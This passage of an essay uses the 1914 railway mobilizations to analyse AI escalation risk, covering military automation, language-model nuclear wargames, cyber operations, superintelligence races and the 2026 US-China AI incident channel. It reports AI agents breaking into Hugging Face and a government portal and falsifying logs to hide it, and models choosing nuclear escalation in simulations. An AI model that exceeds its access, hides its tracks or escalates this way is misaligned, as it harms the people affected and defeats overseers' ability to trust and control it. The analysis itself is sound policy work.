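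The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that commanders under time pressure may defer more and more to a machine's judgement. It says that unless all sides have a way to stop, a person in the loop may only delay escalation, and might even worsen it by adding confusion.

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre argues that competition may push armed forces to remove people from decisions even if they don't want to. He quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond to competitors whose machines made bad decisions but made them faster. The answer depends on the decision, because a navy that is slow to intercept a missile may lose a ship, while a government that takes an extra day to decide on war often loses little. Germany's leaders believed in 1914 that they would lose a great deal by waiting, mainly because of the plan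 their own staff had chosen.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, which "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes China's state news agency, Xinhua, which reported that Xi called more generally for AI to remain "under human control", so the specific military pledge rests on Bessent's account.

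A promise to keep a person in the decision does not set how long that person will have to decide. It is also hard to check, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether software is advising an officer or acting in the officer's place.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* observes that most writing on AI and war focuses on risks such as flash wars and pays less attention to how AI could help in bargaining. Better information can calm a crisis. On 30 July 1914, German intelligence could tell that Russia was mobilizing only four districts, and the General Staff took limited precautions while Bethmann urged Austria-Hungary to negotiate. Software that reliably distinguished partial from general mobilization might give leaders a reason to wait.

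### Language models in crisis games

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave in simulated crises. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by how the scenario was framed.

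In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London summarizes both results and reports a longer game. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved.

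The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, in which the game replaced it with a more severe one. Only the model that had chosen the original action was told that the change was accidental.

The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total. Tactical nuclear weapons appeared in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

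Twelve of the games had a time limit and nine did not. The table gives each model's results against the other two, excluding the games it played against itself.

| Model | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 won, 0 lost | 2 won, 4 lost |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 won, 4 lost | 6 won, 2 lost |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 won, 3 lost | 3 won, 5 lost |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. It rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but used them in every game that had one. In one twelve-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and treated GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

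The design of the game weakens what looks like strong evidence that time pressure makes a cautious system dangerous. Payne acknowledges that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. The rules also gave territory to whichever side escalated further. A model that was losing as the deadline approached could win only by escalating sharply, which may be why GPT-5.2 did so. Twenty-one games are also few for three models and several scenarios. The accident rule caused two of the three cases in which a model reached all-out nuclear war.

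Payne counts the models' references to closing windows of opportunity as support for theories of preventive war. But some of his instructions to the attacking side included the line "this opportunity may not come again", so the models were partly repeating his prompt.

Payne's deadlines also didn't reduce the models' time to think, since the models went through the same steps of reasoning in every turn, however few turns were left. Their position was more like that of a government that expects to be hopelessly behind by 1917 than that of a general who fears his enemy's trains this week. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could gain by acting a few hours first.

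The models did not always escalate, either. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played an alliance crisis, the game lasted 40 turns and neither copy went beyond nuclear signalling. Payne says no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He expects them to influence leaders through work such as assessing escalation and communicating in a crisis. A leader can reject their advice, as the Tsar rejected his generals' advice on 29 July.

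Governments might also be tempted to automate to make their nuclear threats more credible. Payne cites experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automation may have this effect because it leaves people with less control over the threats. A government that built such a system for this reason would be deliberately giving up some of the control that, according to the strong form of the timetable thesis, leaders lost to the railway schedules in 1914.

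The pressure to decide quickly and move first resembles that of the last days of July 1914, but when missiles are involved, leaders have minutes rather than days. How strong this pressure is depends less on the software's speed than on whether a country's forces could survive an attack.

### Cyber operations

A fast cyberattack may not require a fast response. A government that finds an intruder in a ministry's network can usually spend weeks working out who it was, because it will still be able to respond after that. Decision time is short mainly when an attack threatens the government's ability to respond. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the leaders of the US and China.

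Attackers have a reason to act early. Someone who knows of a flaw in a rival's software may lose the chance to use it once the owner repairs it, so it makes sense to break in long before any war and stay hidden. AI that finds flaws faster will give attackers more openings but also help owners close them, and the balance will depend largely on how quickly owners install repairs. The pressure to act early operates over months or years, so it is closer to the pre-war railway race than to the mobilizations.

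AI agents created a different problem in 2026 when they broke into other organizations' computers without orders from any government. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on technology policy, told VOA that an agent breaking into computers in either the United States or China would be a likely reason for one government to alert the other.

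Triolo was discussing when to send an alert and did not claim that anyone had mistaken these intrusions for state attacks. People identified OpenAI's models as the source in both cases, and Australia, as an American ally, had little reason to suspect a hostile act. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese government system during a military crisis, the intrusion would be much harder to explain, especially if the agent had falsified logs. Chinese officials would not be able to tell from Washington's denial alone whether it was honest.

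### The race to advanced AI

Some people believe that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could gain a lasting monopoly on power. In the earlier threshold calculation, this belief makes the loss from waiting enormous, so even a small chance of a rival's success may seem to justify a drastic step. The belief can have this effect even if it is false. German leaders in 1914 acted on an estimate of what a few days were worth that was probably too high.

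In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to respond to such a project with threats of sabotage. They note that states can already threaten each other's AI projects, for instance with cyberattacks. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War situation in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. They say they are describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist, not advocating attacks. If governments maintain this deterrence carefully, they argue, it could discourage dangerous projects and prevent escalation.

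Timing weakens the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack can wait to see whether an apparent attack is real, but sabotage works only before the rival's project succeeds. A government that relies on sabotage has to judge when the project is getting too close to success, and if it believes the rival's lead will be decisive, it will prefer acting too early to acting too late.

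A government would also have to judge a rival's AI with poor information. French officers could count Russia's tracks and work out how many trains they would carry. A foreign government can photograph a data centre, but it cannot tell from the photographs how capable the model inside is.

Supporters of the idea can reply that sabotage need not be severe. A cyberattack that delays a project by a few weeks is much less serious than war, and the delay might give the two governments time to talk. This is plausible if the victim sees the attack as a limited warning. In a crisis, the victim might instead take it for the first stage of a larger attack.

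For now, the AI race puts governments under pressure over years, like the arms race before 1914, rather than over days, like the mobilizations of that July. Germany feared that the Russian army would be much stronger by 1917, and each AI power can similarly fear what its rival will have built in a few years. A government could come to believe it had only days to act if it became convinced that its rival was about to finish a decisive system.

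VOA also quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who says that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks this makes cooperation harder. China's belief may also make sabotage less likely, since a country that expects to catch up can keep competing instead. American restrictions on chip exports could weaken that belief if they succeed.

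Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened its restrictions and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reports that Xi nevertheless gave Trump an unusually warm welcome. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks China needs to stop a spiral of further controls. On this reading, the pressure led China to seek an agreement, which is consistent with the many years before 1914 when the powers competed without fighting.

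### Attempts to gain time in 2026

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that they also set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. In earlier talks, officials had discussed AI agents that get out of control and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the news site Arab48 (2026).

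According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides would alert each other directly to serious incidents and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. After the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese government announced greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times reported no major breakthrough.

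Triolo told VOA that to set the missing rules, each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then need to agree on when an incident was serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of Brookings, who also spoke to VOA, expected the rules to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. A government cannot warn its rival about an escaped agent until the company has noticed and reported it, and both steps use up decision time.

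A channel of this kind shortens each exchange in the calculation but does not lengthen the time available. It would help most in a crisis lasting hours or days, when it could allow several more messages. It would help less if leaders had ten minutes, unless officials had already agreed on what a message would mean.

July 1914 also shows that a fast message helps little when the receiver cannot trust it. The Kaiser and the Tsar could telegraph each other directly. But on 29 July the German attaché in St Petersburg did not believe even the assurances the Russian chief of staff gave him in person. The same problem will arise on an AI incident channel if the first important message is a denial. Routine alerts about minor incidents might help, because each side could check them and learn how honest the other was.

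Keeping people in charge of military decisions could allow more time to make them, but only if both sides do it. If only one side does, its officers will worry about Work's question. In his account of the Shenzhen agreement, Bessent doesn't explain how either country would verify that the other was complying.

In 2026 some people also called for developers to build AI more slowly, which would give governments more time before the most dangerous systems existed. Trump has resisted new restrictions. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", and said this was China's position too. Xi said at the White House that AI development must always remain under human control. That is a different demand, because a country can keep control of its systems and still build them as fast as it can. By late November the two governments had announced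 no agreement to slow down. They expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

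## Does the example support a structural view of risk?

Someone who cites the railways of 1914 may be claiming that they caused the war, that they made it more likely by changing what leaders stood to lose, or only that a technology can do harm while working as intended. These claims require very different amounts of historical evidence.

### Three claims of different strength

The railways caused the war only if their timetables left governments no way to avoid it, and most of the evidence suggests that governments had a way. Russia could have called up four districts without the rest, the Tsar withdrew an order for general mobilization, and the Kaiser halted a division. Germany did lack a second plan in July 1914, but only because its staff officers had stopped updating the one they had.

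The claim about incentives holds only if leaders believed they would lose something by waiting, the railways were part of the reason, and this belief affected what they did. Moltke's memorandum and Bethmann Hollweg's prediction are good evidence for the first two conditions. The third depends on what Germany wanted. If Fischer or Copeland is right, Germany would have fought anyway, and the railways mattered mainly because Germany feared Russia's future strength. Bethmann later gave this view some support. In the debate that Jervis and colleagues published, Trachtenberg quotes him as saying in February 1918 that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". He said the army had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years' time.

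The claim that a working technology can cause harm hardly depends on the July crisis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the scope of the war as well as its outbreak, and no government could have moved or supplied armies of millions without trains. But the railways are an awkward example even of this claim, because general staffs wanted strategic lines and military timetables so that they could fight wars, and they used the trains for that purpose in August 1914. The unintended harm was the shortage of time for diplomacy, and showing that this shortage mattered requires returning to the claim about incentives.

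Zwetsloot and Dafoe assert only the claim about harm from a working technology, and report the claim about incentives as other people's interpretation. But the claim about incentives is more useful to them, because they go on to ask how AI could pressure capable leaders. They suggest checking whether a technology makes defensive steps hard to tell from offensive ones, adds to uncertainty, or makes competition look winner-take-all. July 1914 fits all three. A country that mobilized to protect itself looked much like one preparing to attack, Russia hid its preparations, and French and German planners both counted on an early, decisive victory. Their later example, fossil fuels, mainly illustrates another item on their list, the conflict between private gain and public harm.

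### Would one different person have prevented the war?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe call a risk structural if it would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently. According to *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, this is essentially what the AI researcher Andrew Critch calls a Robust Agent-Agnostic Process, which leads to much the same result whoever takes part in it. The post explains the avalanche comparison by saying that many people might set off the slide, so preventing it would mean stopping every one of them.

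The July crisis was different in this respect. For a general war to begin, Austria-Hungary had to attack Serbia, Russia had to respond, and Germany had to respond to Russia. If any of the three had refused, there might not have been one. Three substitutions help to test this.

Dobrorolsky wrote in 1923 that war could have been avoided in 1914 if men such as Milyutin and Obruchev had been running the Russian army. Trachtenberg cites the remark as a sign that individual choices mattered. Dmitry Milyutin had been war minister in the 1860s and 1870s, and Nikolai Obruchev was later chief of the General Staff. Obruchev's staff revised its plans in 1883, 1887 and 1890, and Sergeev notes that the 1890 schedule already contained two options, one of them for a German attack directed mainly at Russia. A chief used to preparing more than one option might have planned a mobilization against Austria-Hungary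 alone, or at least warned the Tsar in peacetime that the army had no plan for one. He might also have advised waiting, since every corps that Austria-Hungary sent south to fight Serbia was one fewer facing Russia.

But Obruchev had planned early cavalry raids, so he was not an obviously cautious choice. The generals also did not make the decision to stand by Serbia. Trachtenberg, following the historian Dominic Lieven, describes strong sympathy among the Russian elite for fellow Slavs and a press that pushed the government to take risks. A different general would have faced the same press, but a different foreign minister might have mattered more, because Lieven found senior Russians who disagreed fundamentally with Sazonov's policy.

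Tarasov's doubts about Dobrorolsky's motives apply here too, since praising earlier chiefs made the men he had served look worse.

If Moltke had kept the eastern plan, he could have given the Kaiser a better answer on 1 August. Britain would have had less reason to fight if the German army had gone east and stayed out of Belgium. But Germany declared war on Russia that evening, and France was already mobilizing. The war would probably have been smaller or reached the west later, so keeping the plan would have changed the scope of the war more than whether it broke out.

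Replacing Moltke might not have saved the eastern plan. He dropped it because he expected France and Russia to fight together, and another chief might have drawn the same conclusion from their alliance. He kept the western plan without being confident in it. When Conrad asked him in May 1914 what he would do if he did not succeed in the west and the Russians attacked in the east, Moltke shrugged and answered, "I shall do what I can."

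An earlier British warning is the most promising of the three. If Grey had warned Germany before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, Bethmann could have changed course and given up much less. The warning might have worked even on the Germany that Copeland describes, if that Germany was unwilling to fight Britain as well. Trachtenberg thinks that the Russians were too quick with their military measures and the British too slow with their diplomacy, and that events "could easily have been different".

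But a promise to oppose Germany would also have encouraged Germany's rivals. The Russians considered British support so important that Poincaré became irritated and wondered whether they were trying to evade their responsibilities. Russia might have mobilized sooner if it had been sure of that support. Albertini therefore thought Grey should have restrained France and Russia while also making Germany and Austria-Hungary see reason. That would have been hard for Grey to do alone, since the British cabinet was divided over entering the war until the first days of August.

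### That war, or wars of that kind

The British substitution, and perhaps the Russian one, could plausibly have prevented the war of 1914. So the case does not clearly pass Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test if "the risk" means that particular war, though it comes closer to passing if it means a general war sooner or later.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each crisis like July 1914 had a 50 per cent chance of becoming a general war under the actual leaders and a 30 per cent chance under wiser ones. In a single crisis, the wiser leaders reduce the risk by two-fifths. Over four independent crises, the chance of at least one general war is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent, under the actual leaders and 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent, under the wiser ones. That is a reduction of about a fifth, and it shrinks further as the number of crises grows. Better leaders could therefore have greatly reduced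 the risk of war in July 1914 but have had much less effect on the risk over a generation.

The calculation assumes that nothing changes between crises, which is doubtful. Russia expected to be able to mobilize its districts separately by the end of 1914. By 1917, a faster Russian army might have forced Germany to give up its plan of defeating France first. A leader who prevented war in July might have given governments enough time to adopt less dangerous plans. But Germany might instead have foreseen these changes and gone to war in 1915.

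Nobody can settle this question from one case. The war happened once, which is consistent with a risk of 30 per cent or of 90 per cent. It is also hard to imagine changing one thing about a person without changing others. A Moltke who believed that France might stay neutral would probably have given different advice all month. People who imagine someone else in a leader's place also make that choice knowing how the crisis ended. Jervis finds it discouraging for anyone seeking lessons from 1914 that "we cannot tell leaders what they should have done" to avoid the war.

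### Objections to the example

Gavin questioned the railway analogy as applied to cyber weapons. Clarke and Whittlestone, Krueger, and Shah disputed the term "structural risk" rather than the railway example. The history gives grounds for at least four objections to the example.

The most damaging objection is that the rigidity came from plans people had written, not from the railways. Frantz blamed Russia's "rigid mobilization procedure" for leaving general mobilization as the only way to avoid a disorganized partial one. Austria-Hungary also had railways, but according to *The First World War*, its plan allowed trains to be rerouted early on without much loss of time. Conrad's staff had planned for that choice, though they handled it badly.

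Planners wrote rigid plans because such plans worked better on crowded railways and because their rivals were doing the same, so the example still shows that a technology can change incentives. But planners could have prepared different campaigns for the same tracks, and for a time German planners did. Anyone who applies the example to AI should therefore look at both what a system can do and how armies and companies plan to use it.

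The example may also encourage fatalism. If structure caused the war, it may seem that nobody was to blame or could have stopped it. Tarasov reads Christopher Clark's account of 1914 as spreading responsibility so widely among the great powers that guilt stops being a useful idea. A structural reading doesn't have to go that far. A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post lists the degrees of fault that lawyers distinguish: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of a side effect), negligence and accident. Austria-Hungary intended a war with Serbia, and the German and Russian governments were at least reckless about a larger one. They were also under pressure to hurry, but that does not cancel their fault.

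Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that structural risks can be reduced, and that looking further back along the chain of causes reveals more places to intervene. Krueger, who regards most existential risk from AI as structural, says that people who coordinate well could choose not to build the dangerous systems. Steven Byrnes doubts that they could put off advanced AI forever, but agrees that they might delay it for a while.

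Fatalism is still a danger, because believing that war is inevitable can make it more likely. According to the British ambassador in Paris, many people in France in early 1913 thought war was bound to come within two years and that it might be better to have it soon. Sukhomlinov told Kokovtsov in 1912 that war was unavoidable and that Russia would profit by starting it early, though Trachtenberg doubts that he meant it. A leader who thinks this way sees little to lose by mobilizing. Writers on AI who use 1914 to suggest that a race must end in disaster could likewise make readers less willing to try to stop one.

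Another problem is that historians dispute the case. In 1929 Bernadotte Schmitt found it melancholy that four fair-minded authors had used the same materials and still could not agree about the war's origins. Jervis expects such disagreement to last forever. He concludes that if disinterested scholars cannot agree after a century, it is no surprise that leaders in 1914 failed to understand one another. That is a fair defence of the claim about uncertainty, but it doesn't help a reader who has to take the railways' role on trust. Zwetsloot and Dafoe handle the problem reasonably well by mentioning the dispute and resting little on the example. Someone who uses 1914 to argue for a particular policy would need to give readers much more of the history.

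The last objection, which is correct, is that using an analogy to illustrate a mechanism doesn't show how likely that mechanism is to operate with AI. Facts about the trains through Cologne, for example, don't help us estimate the chance that software will find a submarine. The case can still help people decide what to measure, such as how much a government would lose by waiting a day, or whether its rival can tell a limited military step from a general one. Answering those questions requires evidence about AI and the forces that use it.

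### What would have helped

In a comment on Krueger's post, zeshen defends the old categories because each suggests a different remedy. With guns, for example, safety rules reduce accidents, laws reduce misuse, and better relations between states reduce the use of guns in war. The two readings of 1914 also suggest different remedies, though these overlap.

| Measure | Reading that suggests it | What it might have changed in 1914 | Main weakness |
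|---|---|---|---|
| Slack in the plans | Structural | A later attack on Liège would have left time for more messages | A side that waits alone may fall behind |
| Prepared partial options | Structural | Russia could have threatened Austria-Hungary without spoiling its general plan | Governments may use a cheap threat more often |
| Agreed pauses | Structural | Armies could have stayed at their depots while diplomats talked | Someone has to define, monitor and enforce the pause |
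| Civilian knowledge of plans | Agency | Ministers could have questioned the Liège attack in peacetime | They may understand the danger and go ahead |
| Better leaders | Agency | Britain might have warned Germany earlier | No country can count on having them in a crisis |

Agreed pauses would have been the hardest to arrange. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that states need a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, the technical means to monitor those lines, and the political means to punish a state that crosses them. In 1914 the powers had no shared definition of mobilization, although their agents could have partly monitored a pause. Germany's ultimatum of 31 July demanded that Russia stop mobilizing without offering to do the same, and a pause on those terms would have favoured Germany.

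A simple limit is easier to monitor than a complicated one. The French ten-kilometre order was clear enough for both sides to understand, although France adopted it alone. Krueger similarly thinks it would be easier to coordinate around never building human-level AI than around building it only once it is safe, presumably because people would argue about what counts as safe.

A government can inform its civilian leaders about military plans without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But Bethmann knew roughly what the army would do, and this helped him little because there was no second plan to ask for. Prepared alternatives help only if ministers know about them early enough to use them and the staff has practised them.

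A regular peacetime review would help under either reading. Ministers would ask the general staff which enemies it could mobilize against separately, what the army would do on each day, and how late they could stop or redirect mobilization. Russian ministers would have learned before the crisis that the army had no plan for mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone. German ministers would have learned about the planned attack on Liège and the decision to drop the eastern plan. The review would also have given the staff a reason to prepare more than one plan.

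The two kinds of remedy worked together in November 1912, when Kokovtsov had both the judgement to oppose a partial mobilization and a safer measure to offer instead. Without that measure, he could only have asked the Tsar to do nothing.
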